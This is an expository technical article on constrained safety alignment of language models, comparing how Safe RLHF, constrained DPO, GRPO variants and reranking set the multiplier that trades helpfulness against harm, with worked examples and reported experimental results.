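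In the three-response example, the number of candidates determines whether the average cost stays below the ceiling of 0.3. At λ = 2.99, the combined scores r − λc are 0 for the refusal, 1.40 for the careful answer and 0.01 for the harmful one. With 20 candidates, at least one is almost always the careful answer, and the average cost is 0.20. With only two candidates, the system returns the harmful answer a third of the time, and the average cost is 0.44.

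Chittepu and colleagues treat their λ as exact for whole-response methods such as best-of-N, but the example suggests it is only approximate. They warn that N should be at least as large as the number of responses per prompt used in the calibration, and they used 20 for both. In their tests, the average cost of the chosen responses was about 0.13 below the ceiling for most of the ceilings that had an effect. A developer could avoid the mismatch by running the bisection on the average cost of the top-ranked responses, which also never rises as λ increases.

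The LARA experiments used Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, two small models first fine-tuned to follow instructions. The calibration gave λ = 0.6 for Llama and 2.0 for Qwen. Recalculating λ on 10,000 resamples of the prompts to guard against chance variation took about two minutes.

On 1,024 test prompts, separate reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project scored the Llama responses. Among the methods that leave the model unchanged, reranking with the calibrated λ gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. Setting λ = 0 gave highly harmful responses, while λ = 2 made responses less helpful and only marginally safer. Calibrated reranking was about as harmless as SafeDPO, a training method that builds safety into DPO, and more helpful. Safe RLHF, which also trains the model, achieved a better balance than reranking and the best overall.

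When GPT-4o mini rated the same responses, λ made little difference to either helpfulness or harmlessness. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o mini, whose ratings for the two qualities had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. It seems to have rated overall quality both times. That is plausible, but shared errors in the scoring models could also explain the result. The models used for selection and those used for evaluation come from closely related Peking University data, so reranking may exploit errors they have in common. Human ratings of the same responses could show which explanation is right.

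The method also applies to systems that use a score to adjust each next token, but its link to the constraint is looser there because the exact next-token probabilities depend on every way the response could continue, which is too much to compute. The scoring models rated all three token-level systems tested as less helpful than the unguided model. The strongest of the three learned to predict the score of the finished response from its beginning.

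Chittepu and colleagues also prove a limit on the error in λ that shrinks as the numbers of prompts and responses grow. The limit contains factors that grow exponentially as β shrinks. If both scores lie between −1 and 1, λ is at most 1, and β = 0.1, then it would take more than 10⁷⁰ responses per prompt to bring the term for sampled responses below 0.1. So although the theorem shows that the estimate converges, a developer can't use it to judge whether 20 responses are enough. Huang and colleagues' measurements are more useful for that, and they suggest that 20 is somewhat low for a strict bound.

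### When the network falls short of the formula

All of these calculations assume that a policy can assign any probabilities to responses. A real network can produce only the policies its weights can represent, and training may not find the best of those.

Suppose a network can't distinguish the careful answer from the harmful one in the example, so it always gives them equal probability and can only learn how often to refuse. An answer then has an average reward of 2.5 and an average cost of 0.6. If the developer trains this network with λ = 2.99, its best policy is to answer 80 percent of the time, with an average cost of 0.48. To meet the ceiling of 0.3, it would have to refuse half the time, which requires a λ of 5.3. A multiplier calculated in advance for the ideal policy can therefore be too small for the network the developer trains.

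Strong duality can also fail. The argument for it assumes the policy can change smoothly as λ rises, but a network might be unable to represent the policies in between. In an extreme case, it could only refuse every time or give the harmful answer every time. As λ passes 3, the best choice jumps from a cost of 1 to a cost of 0, and no λ produces an average cost of 0.3. Only the refusing policy is feasible, and its objective is −1.10. The lowest value of the dual function is −0.20, so no feasible policy can reach that upper limit.

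*ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which trains language models to turn questions into database queries, gives a general bound on this difference. The bound depends mainly on how closely the network can approximate an arbitrary policy, and the difference disappears if the network can represent every policy. Large networks are flexible enough that the difference may often be small, but nobody can calculate it from a model's size.

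The practical safeguard is to measure the trained model's average score on fresh responses and, if it misses the bound, to change λ and train again. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* describes a 2025 method that alternates between training the network at the current λ and updating λ. This takes more computation than training once, but each update is based on the network's actual behavior and doesn't assume that the network has reached the ideal policy.

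## Adjusting the multiplier during training

Safe RLHF adjusts λ at every training step instead of calculating it in advance.

### The Safe RLHF training loop

Dai and colleagues start each round with λ at 0.5 or 1 and then repeat four steps:

1. Sample two responses from the current model to each prompt in a batch.
2. Score every response with the reward model and the cost model, and update a moving average of the cost.
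3. Update the model to increase (r − λc)/(1 + λ), minus the KL penalty.
4. Update the multiplier, raising it if the average cost is above the ceiling d and lowering it if the average is below: ln λ ← ln λ + α · λ · (average cost − d).

The third step uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Extra networks called critics predict the reward and cost a response will receive. PPO makes the response's tokens more likely if its combined score is higher than predicted and less likely if it is lower. To keep each update small, PPO stops rewarding further change in a token's probability once it has moved by about 10 percent. Dai and colleagues also keep training the model on Alpaca's original example answers.

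Dividing by 1 + λ makes the weights on reward and cost sum to 1, so a large multiplier doesn't make the updates larger. Both weights are 0.5 at λ = 1, while at λ = 4 the reward has a weight of 0.2 and the cost 0.8. But because the KL penalty enters both the reward and the cost, its strength in r − λc is β(1 + λ), which grows with λ. However large λ becomes, the policy can therefore only approach one proportional to π_ref · exp(−c/β). In the earlier example with a refusal, a careful answer and a harmful one, where β was 1, that policy has an average cost of 0.24, so this loop could meet a ceiling of 0.3 but not 0.2. With β = 0.1, the value Dai and colleagues used, the lowest average cost it could reach would be 0.02.

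The fourth step multiplies λ by exp(α · λ · (average cost − d)), which keeps λ positive. With α = 0.04, λ = 1 and an average cost 2 above the ceiling, one update raises λ by about 8 percent. Because the exponent contains λ, a small multiplier recovers slowly. At the same excess cost, λ needs about 110 updates to rise from 0.1 to 1 and about 1,240 to rise from 0.01 to 1. Dai and colleagues' training curve for the first round covers about 300 steps. If the model stayed well below the ceiling for a long time and then became less safe, λ could take most of a run to grow large enough to enforce the constraint again.

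### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Over the three rounds that Dai and colleagues ran in 2023, the share of harmful responses fell from 53.08 to 2.45 percent. Annotators also compared the models' responses in pairs, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. The final model scored 363.86 points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 237.98 higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, this means annotators would prefer its response about 89 percent of the time for helpfulness and 80 percent for harmlessness. When GPT-4 compared the responses, the gains were 244.91 for helpfulness and 268.31 for harmlessness.

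The improvement can't all be attributed to the constraint. The second round included 464 of the researchers' attack prompts and the third included 636, and Dai and colleagues say these helped make the models more harmless. The evaluation set included a tenth of the attack prompts from each round, so the later models had trained on prompts similar to some of those in the evaluation. The scoring models, the training prompts and the ceiling also changed between rounds, and nobody repeated the three rounds without a constraint.

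A one-round comparison removes some of these differences. Using the first round's responses, the researchers collected a single overall preference for each pair and trained a model with ordinary PPO. The model became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. Because both the annotation and the training objective changed, this test doesn't isolate the effect of adjusting λ. A separate comparison with fixed weights comes closer to isolating it.

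Dai and colleagues evaluated models from different points in each training run and chose one that was well trained but not yet overoptimized, rather than automatically keeping the last one. This choice matters even more if λ and the policy never settle.

### Why the two updates can oscillate

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* illustrates the problem with one prompt and two possible responses. The helpful response has r = 1 and g = −0.7, and the safe response has r = 0 and g = 0.3. The average of g must be at least 0, so the model may give the helpful response at most 30 percent of the time. The reference policy already gives it exactly 30 percent of the time, so that policy is the best feasible one. The correct multiplier λ is 1, because both responses then have a combined score r + λg of 0.3 and training favors neither.

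With β = 0.05 and a step size of 0.6 for both updates, the values in the example, training can start at the right policy and still move away from it. If λ starts at 0, the first 15 updates go as follows:

| Updates | Probability of the helpful response | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 1.09 |
| 9 | 0.65 | 1.98 |
| 12 | 0.18 | 2.32 |
| 15 | 0.03 | 1.97 |

By the sixth update λ has reached its correct value, but the model gives the helpful response 83 percent of the time, so λ keeps rising. When the probability of that response returns to about 30 percent, λ is above 2 and keeps pushing it down. The model then becomes far safer than necessary, λ falls, and eventually the cycle starts again.

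The cause is delay. Near the solution, a small error grows by about 2 percent per update if both updates use values from the previous step. If the λ update uses responses from the newly updated policy instead, the error shrinks by about 1.5 percent per update. But a moving average of the cost, like the one in Safe RLHF, also adds delay. If the newest batch has a weight of 0.3 in that average, the error again grows by about 4 percent per update.

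The optimistic method corrects for delay by extrapolating. When it updates λ, it replaces the latest gap between the average score and the bound, g_t, with 2g_t − g_{t−1}. If the average cost was 0.5 above the ceiling at the previous step and is 0.4 above it now, the method uses 0.3, the value the gap would reach if the trend continued. λ therefore rises more slowly as the cost falls toward the ceiling. In the two-response example, this change alone makes small errors shrink by about 1 percent per update. The full method also predicts the policy's next step and uses that prediction to update λ.

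The accompanying proof shows that the final policy and the final λ converge to the solution if training can set every response's probability exactly. With a real network, they converge only to a region around the solution, and the size of that region depends on the errors in each update. Proofs for the ordinary method usually cover only the average over all the policies produced during training, which is of limited use to a developer who deploys the final policy. Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that Safe RLHF's algorithm came without a guaranteed convergence rate, and they prove such rates for two related algorithms that don't fit a reward model.

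The optimistic method also did better than the ordinary updates in a test on Alpaca-7B, ending with higher average reward and better average safety as scored by Safe RLHF's own reward and cost models. The researchers deliberately chose large steps to make ordinary training unstable. Their learning rate for the model was about five times Safe RLHF's, and their step size for λ was 0.5 instead of 0.01 to 0.04. The result shows that the correction helps training tolerate large steps, but its benefit at Safe RLHF's smaller steps is untested.

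### Adjusting λ without reinforcement learning

PPO also takes a lot of computation. Dai and colleagues report in an appendix to the conference version that each round of training took 10 to 20 hours on eight 80-gigabyte graphics cards. DPO, which trains on stored pairs of responses, needs less computation, and two groups have combined it with an adjustable multiplier.

*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) relabels the stored pairs by r − λc for the current λ, much as in One-Shot Safety Alignment, and trains a model on the new labels with DPO. It then estimates the trained model's average cost, adjusts λ accordingly, and repeats both steps. Each adjustment is based on a policy that has finished training, which removes much of the delay that causes the oscillation, but every adjustment requires another DPO run.

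They tested the method on Llama-2-7B with a ceiling of 0, using 2,000 *BeaverTails* prompts and five responses to each:

| Model | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| DPO for helpfulness | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| Safe RLHF, first round | 0.39 | −11.64 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |

As Liu and colleagues conclude, λ = 0.4 is the best setting under the constrained problem because it gives the highest reward among the models that meet the ceiling. But that model's average cost of −0.58 is barely below zero compared with the spread of its costs, so if the costs were spread roughly evenly around the average, nearly half of its responses had positive costs. The Safe RLHF model was far safer than the ceiling required and had a lower reward as a result. It also started from Alpaca-7B instead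 of Llama-2-7B, so the differences don't come from the training method alone.

Constrained DPO still needs a reward model and a cost model to relabel the pairs. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, found a way to train on the annotators' original harmlessness comparisons. They first train a model π_r for helpfulness alone with DPO. By the identity behind DPO, r then equals β · log(π_r/π_ref), and r − λc equals β · log(π/π_ref) for its best policy π, each up to a term that depends only on the prompt. Subtracting the second from the first and dividing by λ gives:

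c(x,y) = (β/λ) · log(π_r(y|x)/π(y|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term cancels within a pair. If annotators judged y₁ more harmful than y₂, the loss is:

−log σ((β/λ) · [log(π(y₂|x)/π_r(y₂|x)) − log(π(y₁|x)/π_r(y₁|x))])

Minimizing this loss shifts probability from y₁ to y₂, relative to their probabilities under π_r. It requires two trained models, π_r and π, instead of three.

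Du and colleagues use the same loss as Wachi and colleagues' stepwise method does when its safety step uses DPO, but they add a way to adjust λ and a proof that covers the adjustment. Annotators judge several times whether each of the model's new responses is safe. The algorithm estimates a response's cost by applying the inverse of the logistic function to the share of "unsafe" judgements. If 9 judgements in 10 are "unsafe", the estimate is log 9, or about 2.2. The algorithm then averages these estimates and changes λ in proportion to the result. Its guarantee applies to a model drawn at random from all those it trains, not to the last one.

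Because repeated human judgements are expensive, the researchers did not run the algorithm in this form. They trained some models at fixed values of λ from 1 to 4. They also trained an adaptive version, starting from the λ = 2 model and using a Safe RLHF cost model to adjust λ during less than an hour of further training. This version therefore needed an additional scoring model. On test prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, the adaptive model had a better combination of reward and cost than the models trained at fixed λ, but a worse one than Safe RLHF's third-round model. The evaluation used other scoring models from the Safe RLHF project, which gave the adaptive version an advantage over models that had not used a cost model from the same family.

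### How GRPO can cancel the multiplier

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, keeps reinforcement learning but removes PPO's critics. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, and GRPO compares each response's score s_i with the rest of its group:

A_i = (s_i − mean(s)) / std(s)

The result, A_i, is the advantage. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation puts the advantages from every group on the same scale, whether the group's scores differ by 0.1 or by 10.

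The obvious way to add a constraint is to use the combined score s = r − λc, which gives:

A_i = [(r_i − mean(r)) − λ(c_i − mean(c))] / std(r − λc)

The numerator is what the constrained problem calls for, but the denominator also depends on λ. In one common case the two effects cancel completely. Suppose p is the probability, according to a scoring model, that a response gives harmful help, and the reward on harmful prompts is 1 − p. Subtracting a penalty of λp makes the combined score 1 − (1 + λ)p. Its distance from the group's mean is −(1 + λ)(p_i − mean(p)), and its standard deviation is (1 + λ) · std(p), so:

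A_i = −(p_i − mean(p)) / std(p)

The multiplier λ drops out, so every group of responses still has the same total influence on the model. The multiplier was meant to make harmful prompts count for more relative to benign ones.

When reward and cost both vary within a group, λ still affects which responses score above average but has a limited effect on the size of the update. If reward and cost are uncorrelated and vary equally, raising λ from 4 to 10 increases the weight on cost only from 0.97 to 0.995, while the weight on reward falls from 0.24 to 0.10. Raising λ therefore works mainly by reducing the weight on reward, and it can't give extra influence to the prompts where the model is most harmful.

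Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, describe the distortion in terms of an effective multiplier. Let z(r_i) and z(c_i) be the reward and cost after standardizing each within the group. The advantage is then:

A_i = (σ_r/σ_s) · z(r_i) − λ(σ_c/σ_s) · z(c_i)

Here σ_r, σ_c and σ_s are the standard deviations of the reward, the cost and the combined score. The effective multiplier on the standardized cost is λσ_c/σ_s, which varies between groups. With several constraints, raising one multiplier also reduces the effective weight of the others, because they all share the denominator σ_s.

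### Standardizing before adding

The remedy in Constrained GRPO, published in February 2026, is to standardize the reward and the cost separately and only then add them:

A_i = z(r_i) − λ · z(c_i)

λ now has the same effective weight in every group. (In practice, Girgis and colleagues also scale the weights so that they add up to 1.) They point out that this doesn't exactly preserve the original problem, since it measures cost relative to the spread within each group. Suppose the cost is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. If one response in a group of eight violates the constraint, its standardized cost is 2.65, but if four do, each has a standardized cost of only 1. A rare violation therefore counts for more than a common one.

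Their experiments show that standardizing after adding can make enforcement too strong or too weak. In a simple grid world, an agent had to reach a goal while limiting two violations, stepping on lava and running its battery low, to at most 1 percent of cases each. Standardizing after adding pushed violations almost to zero early in training, even though the multipliers were small. Standardizing before adding let violations rise toward the permitted level and made training more stable.

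The opposite happened in a driving simulation. The developers required the car to stay within the drivable area 99 percent of the time. When they standardized last, the multiplier for this constraint climbed almost to its maximum, yet the car stayed within the area in only 88.7 percent of the real-world test scenes. When they standardized first, the figure rose to 92.8 percent, still below the requirement.

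Girgis and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 language models on school mathematics problems, with short answers as the goal and correctness as one of the constraints. When they standardized first, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 73.1 to 88.7 percent, although its answers were about twice as long. These tests cover constraint enforcement in general, but none measures harmful responses.

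### A refusal score that was too high

In *Safety as a Budget* (November 2026), Han tested GRPO on harmful requests using Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that accepts text and images, and found a second problem besides the canceled multiplier. Han set two limits, each with its own multiplier: harmful help on at most 10 percent of harmful prompts, and refusals on at most 10 percent of benign ones. A 4-billion-parameter open model, not trained for the task, estimated the probability that each response was harmful or a refusal.

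This scoring model ranked responses well but estimated rates poorly. On benign prompts, it estimated an average refusal probability of 0.18 when the labeled rate was 0.02. A multiplier stops changing only when the scoring model's average equals the limit, and the true rate then equals the limit minus the scoring model's average error. With a limit of 0.10 and an error of 0.16, the true refusal rate would have to be −0.06, which is impossible. The refusal multiplier therefore kept rising, to between 1.5 and 3.0, even though the model being trained rarely refused benign prompts. The resulting pressure against refusing also made the limit on harmful help harder to meet.

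To confirm that errors in the average were responsible, Han distorted the scores of a different scoring model while keeping their order. Raising the probabilities to the power 0.3, which makes them larger, drove both multipliers to their maximum of 10 in each of three runs. Raising them to the power 3, which makes them smaller, caused the harm multiplier to fall back to zero, and the model was no safer than one trained without limits. A ranking test would have given the same result for the original scores and both distorted sets, so good ranking accuracy doesn't show that a scoring model is fit to control a multiplier.

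The canceled multiplier was a separate failure that remained after Han corrected the scores. Under standard GRPO, the harm multiplier reached values between 3.2 and 4.7, but the model did not become safer. Over three runs, an average of 10.2 percent of responses to test prompts were harmful, compared with 8.9 percent for standard GRPO with no limits.

The repair has two parts. The first is a correction that converts the scoring model's probabilities into accurate rates. Han fit it using a language model's labels for a sample of the responses from training. About 200 labels per question reduced the average error to about 0.01. The correction applies only to the penalty and the λ update. The basic reward keeps the original probabilities because the correction is a step function, which gives some different responses the same score and would remove information GRPO needs to compare them.

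The second part is to calculate advantages in a way that preserves λ. Han tried leaving out the division by the standard deviation and also tried Constrained GRPO's separate standardization. The table gives the share of harmful responses to 1,037 adversarial test prompts, averaged over three runs:

| How GRPO scales the scores | No limits | Limits, original scores | Limits, corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
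| Standardizes the combined score | 8.9% | not reported | 10.2% |
| Doesn't divide by the standard deviation | 13.1% | 11.9% | 6.1% |
| Standardizes each score first | 8.9% | 7.6% | 4.8% |

Correcting the scores alone did nothing for standard GRPO, and the methods that preserve λ improved only slightly without corrected scores. With both changes, harmful responses fell by almost half compared with standard GRPO. On HADES, a set of image-based attacks not used in training, they fell from 28.9 to 12.8 percent.

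The safer model refused 4.0 percent of 100 benign test prompts written to look risky, up from 1.3 percent with standard GRPO but still within the limit of 10 percent. The original model, instructed to decline harmful requests but given no further training, had a similar harm rate of 5.0 percent but refused 25 percent of the same benign prompts.

The measured harm rate still depends on the judge. The same language model produced the labels for the correction and judged the test responses, though a correction fitted to a different model's labels worked almost as well. Han then had a stricter judge, which could see the images, evaluate one run of the version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. By its ratings, correcting the scores lowered harmful responses from 20.8 to 12.6 percent. The improvement was as clear as before, but the repaired model was still above the 10 percent limit.

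## A constraint compared with a fixed weighted sum

Adjusting λ during training requires an accurate cost model, a step size for λ and some protection against oscillation. A developer can avoid all of this by choosing a weight w in advance and training on r + w·g, or equivalently r − w·c, throughout. Dai and colleagues argue that a constraint does better than any fixed weight. This could mean that a constraint leads to policies no fixed weight can produce, or only that a good threshold is easier to find than a good weight. The evidence for these two claims is different.

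### When a fixed weight gives the same policy

With a KL penalty and a policy that can assign any probabilities, the constrained solution maximizes, at the right λ, r + λg minus the KL penalty. A developer who fixes w at that λ trains on the same objective and gets the same policy. The earlier example had a refusal (r = 0, c = 0), a careful answer (r = 2, c = 0.2) and a harmful answer (r = 3, c = 1). A ceiling of 0.3 on the average cost required λ = 2.99, and fixing w at 2.99 gives the same probabilities.

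Chittepu and colleagues rely on this equivalence. They never update λ after calculating it, so their method is a fixed weighted sum whose weight comes from a threshold.

Conversely, every fixed weight solves a constrained problem with an implicit threshold, and this holds under weaker conditions. Suppose training at a fixed weight finds the best policy the network can represent, and that policy has an average cost of 0.4. Any representable policy with an average cost of 0.4 or less and a higher reward after the KL penalty would have scored higher on the weighted sum, so no such policy exists. The trained policy therefore solves the constrained problem with a threshold of 0.4. The two approaches can differ only if some thresholds correspond to no weight, or if the developer picks the wrong weight.

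### Policies that have to mix at random

Without a KL penalty, some thresholds have no corresponding weight. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. In its simplest version, only the first step counts, so it can be restated with two prompts. Three quarters of the time, the user sends a risky prompt. Refusing it gives r = 0 and g = 0, and complying gives r = 1 and g = −1. The rest of the time, the user sends a harmless prompt, and any response gives r = 1 and g = 1. The average of g must be at least 0.

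If the policy refuses the risky prompt with probability p, the averages are:

average reward = 0.75 · (1 − p) + 0.25

average g = −0.75 · (1 − p) + 0.25

The average of g reaches 0 only if p is at least 2/3. Refusing lowers the reward, so the best policy refuses with probability exactly 2/3 and has an average reward of 0.5.

On the risky prompt, a weighted sum gives refusing a score of 0 and complying a score of 1 − w. If w is below 1, the best policy always complies and the average of g is −0.5, which breaks the bound. If w is above 1, the best policy always refuses, and the average reward drops to 0.25. At w = 1, the correct multiplier, both responses score 0, so every value of p is equally good. Maximizing the weighted sum therefore doesn't favor the policy that refuses two times in three over the one that always complies.

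Ding and colleagues use "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that adding the constraint to the reward at the right weight turns a constrained problem into an ordinary one. The best policy for a constrained problem may have to randomize, but an ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that never does, and standard algorithms usually return such a policy. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) notes an exception: when the threshold is near the highest or lowest achievable value, one score dominates and a policy that never randomizes comes close to the best. The paper also shows that adjusting the multiplier doesn't automatically find the right mixture. When a simulated walker was trained to keep its height below a limit, it swung between walking normally and lying on the ground within a single training run.

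The KL penalty removes the tie. If the reference policy refuses the risky prompt half the time, the best policy at weight w complies with probability σ((1 − w)/β). This probability is one third when w = 1 + β · log 2, which is 1.07 at β = 0.1, so a fixed weight now produces the required mixture.

But when β is small, a small error in the weight can change compliance a lot. At β = 0.1, a weight of 1 gives 50 percent compliance and a weight of 1.2 gives 12 percent. At β = 0.01, raising the weight from 1 to 1.02 has the same effect. The exact equivalence does not hold for training recipes that omit the KL penalty, as many recipes for reasoning models do.

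Even then, the loss may be small if the prompts are varied, because with one constraint the best policy needs to randomize on at most one prompt. In the example, a single prompt makes up three quarters of the traffic, so changing the response to it moves the average of g by 0.75. Suppose instead that there are 10,000 equally common prompts, and the best response to each changes at a slightly different weight. As w rises, the policy switches to safer responses one prompt at a time, and each switch moves the average by only a ten-thousandth of the difference between the two responses' scores. Some weight therefore brings the average very close to any threshold that matters. The scalarization fallacy is mathematically correct, but it makes almost no difference for an ideal policy on realistic traffic.

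### Trade-offs that no weight reaches

A real network can't change its response to one prompt at a time, because the same weights produce all its responses. A small change in w might shift its behavior on thousands of similar prompts at once. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, illustrate the problem with a function of one variable:

minimize cos(x)  subject to  sin(x) ≤ ε,  with x between 0 and π/2

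Here x can stand for a network's only adjustable parameter, cos(x) for the helpfulness it loses, and sin(x) for its cost. If the cost can be at most ε = 0.6, the best choice is x ≈ 0.64, where the helpfulness loss is 0.8 and the cost is exactly 0.6. The correct multiplier is 0.75.

Minimizing cos(x) + 0.75 · sin(x) doesn't recover this solution. The sum is 1 at x = 0, 0.75 at x = π/2 and 1.25 at x = 0.64, so the constrained solution is where the weighted sum is highest. No weight puts the minimum between x = 0 and x = π/2. Any weight below 1 puts it at x = π/2, where the cost is 1, and any weight above 1 puts it at x = 0, where the cost is 0 but the loss is 1.

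On a plot of the loss and cost of every policy the network can represent, minimizing a weighted sum finds the points where a straight line touches the plot from below, so it misses any point inside a dent. Ramirez and colleagues add that a developer can't check for a dent at the chosen threshold without knowing the trade-off curve there, and finding that out amounts to solving the constrained problem.

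An adjustable multiplier doesn't solve this problem by itself, because the ordinary updates fail to converge in the same example. Ramirez and colleagues found the solution at every ceiling they tested only after damping the updates with a proportional-integral controller, which makes λ respond to the current violation as well as to the sum of past ones.

For a bound on an average, a simpler remedy is to choose at random between two policies for each request. Using x = 0 for 40 percent of requests and x = π/2 for the other 60 percent gives an average cost of 0.6 and an average loss of 0.4, half the loss of the best single setting that meets the bound. This works because mixing two policies averages their scores. The KL penalty doesn't remove the advantage, since the divergence of a mixture is never greater than the average of the two divergences. Training with fixed weights can therefore find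 both policies for a mixture that beats the constrained solution for a single network. However, the mixture would send most requests to the more harmful model, which a developer would have trouble defending even though the bound allows it.

The one-variable example shows that dents can exist but not how often they occur in language models. Large networks are flexible, and training them on varied prompts may leave few dents that matter. In theory, a constraint can reach policies that no weight can, but this hasn't yet been shown to matter much in practice.

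### What a weight and a threshold depend on

The practical difference is larger. A threshold fixes the average cost and lets the weight vary, while a fixed weight does the opposite.

Suppose a developer uses w = 3 in the three-response example, which gives an average cost of 0.30. A new reward model then raises the harmful answer's reward from 3 to 5. With the same weight, the probability of the harmful answer rises from 17 to 59 percent and the average cost rises to 0.66. If the developer had instead set a ceiling of 0.3, λ would rise to about 5.22 and the average cost would stay at 0.3.

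The next table shows how this change and others affect the same example. All costs are in the original units and apply to the original prompt.

| Change | Average cost at w = 3 | Average cost under a ceiling of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Harmful answer's reward rises from 3 to 5 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| Every reward doubles | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Every cost doubles | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Every cost rises by 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
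| Half of all prompts are now harmless, with zero cost | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The second and third rows are reasons to prefer the threshold. Reward models have no natural scale, and developers often retrain them, as Dai and colleagues did in each of their three rounds. A weight that suited one reward model may be far too low for the next.

Neither method has an advantage when every cost doubles, because a ceiling of 0.3 becomes twice as strict and a weight of 3 has the effect of a weight of 6.

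The last two rows favor the fixed weight. Adding the same amount to every response's cost doesn't change which response to a prompt scores higher, so it has no effect on training at a fixed weight. Under a ceiling, the same shift raises λ from 2.99 to about 4.4 and makes the policy refuse more. A fixed weight therefore works even when the cost's zero point is arbitrary.

The last row shows a less obvious risk. With a ceiling on the average cost, the best response to one prompt depends on which other prompts are in the training set, which isn't the case with a fixed weight. If half of the prompts become harmless, the risky ones can average 0.6, and λ falls to about 1. The policy then gives the harmful answer to a risky prompt about half the time, up from one time in six. Adding ordinary questions without changing the ceiling therefore makes the model more dangerous on risky prompts. Averaging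 the cost over only the risky prompts would prevent this.

Ramirez and colleagues say that thresholds transfer between tasks and models more naturally than weights because a threshold has the same units as the quantity it limits. This is convincing for quantities such as refusal rates or token counts, but less so for a learned cost, whose units can change whenever someone retrains the cost model.

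### Safe RLHF against seven fixed weights

Dai and colleagues tested the claim by training Alpaca-7B on r − νc with seven fixed values of ν, from 0.01 to 100. They compared each model's responses with those of the original Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Fixed weight ν | Reported result |
|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.5 | Over-optimized one goal at the expense of the other |
| 1, 2 | Smaller improvements than Safe RLHF |
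| 5, 10, 100 | Over-optimized one goal at the expense of the other |

They conclude that adjusting the multiplier works better than keeping a fixed balance. They attribute this to λ falling once the model meets its safety constraint, so that training stops pushing for more harmlessness than the constraint requires.

This result needs explaining, because in the ideal case a model trained at the right fixed weight should do as well as Safe RLHF. The right weight may not have been among the seven tested. None were between 2 and 5, and in the three-response example those two weights give average costs of 0.43 and 0.18, on either side of the ceiling of 0.3. But a model trained at the wrong weight should still be on the same trade-off curve, with more of one quality and less of the other, so this doesn't explain why weights of 1 and 2 would be worse overall.

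The KL penalty may be part of the answer. Safe RLHF divides the combined score by 1 + λ and puts half of the KL penalty into the reward and half into the cost. Relative to r − λc, the penalty therefore has strength β(1 + λ)/2, which grows with λ. The formula for the fixed-weight runs doesn't divide by 1 + λ. If the researchers added the usual penalty of strength β to that formula, Safe RLHF's KL penalty was three times as strong as the fixed-weight run's at a weight of 5 and equal to it at a weight of 1. A weaker penalty allows a policy to exploit errors in the scoring models, which would make the fixed-weight models look worse to anyone judging their actual responses. If the penalties did differ in this way, the experiment compared two strengths of KL penalty as well as two ways of setting the weight.

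A fairer test would be to train again with λ fixed at the value it settled at in a Safe RLHF run and everything else unchanged. If the two models turned out equally good, adjusting λ would help only by finding the weight. If the model trained with an adjusted λ were still better, the way λ changed during training would matter too, which the theory of ideal policies doesn't predict.

The test also used a single 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. A later comparison by Du and colleagues also favored an adaptive multiplier over fixed ones, but their adaptive model used an extra cost model. Neither experiment shows that a well-chosen fixed weight is worse than a constraint.

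### Should constraints be the default?

Ramirez and colleagues make the broadest case for constraints, arguing that in deep learning generally, a fixed weighted sum is usually the wrong place to start when a requirement is non-negotiable. Besides the problem with non-convex trade-off curves, they object to the effort of finding a weight and the loss of accountability.

One experiment compared how hard the two methods are to tune, using a small classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70 percent. Of 20 fixed weights spanning six orders of magnitude, the 14 smallest left the average between about 50 and 54 percent, and the other six raised it to 75 percent or more. When the same 20 numbers were used as step sizes for an adjustable multiplier, 15 of them brought the average within one percentage point of the target. The five smallest failed because the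 multiplier grew too slowly. The runs that hit the target had an accuracy of 84 percent, compared with 74 percent for the fixed weight that came closest.

They acknowledge that a finer search between weights of 1 and 2.15 might well have found one that worked. So the experiment shows that a wide range of step sizes works, whereas the weight has to be chosen fairly exactly. In another test, they trained a network in which at least half of the parameters had to be zero. Finding a suitable weight by bisection took seven full training runs, while a constrained method needs only one. Adjusting the multiplier added about 5 percent to the time per run in the first test and less than 2 percent in the second.

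This argument is weaker for language models when a developer can calculate λ in advance from stored responses, as Huang and colleagues did. The developer may still need a second or third training run to correct the result, but doesn't have to guess λ from a range spanning six orders of magnitude.

The accountability argument for a constraint doesn't depend on the points above. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of a language model that is supposed to produce no unsafe responses. A model trained on a weighted sum may still produce a few in exchange for slightly more helpfulness, without anyone having stated that this exchange is acceptable. Lowering the safety weight later looks like routine tuning, whereas raising a ceiling on unsafe responses from 1 percent to 2 percent is a visible decision that others can question.

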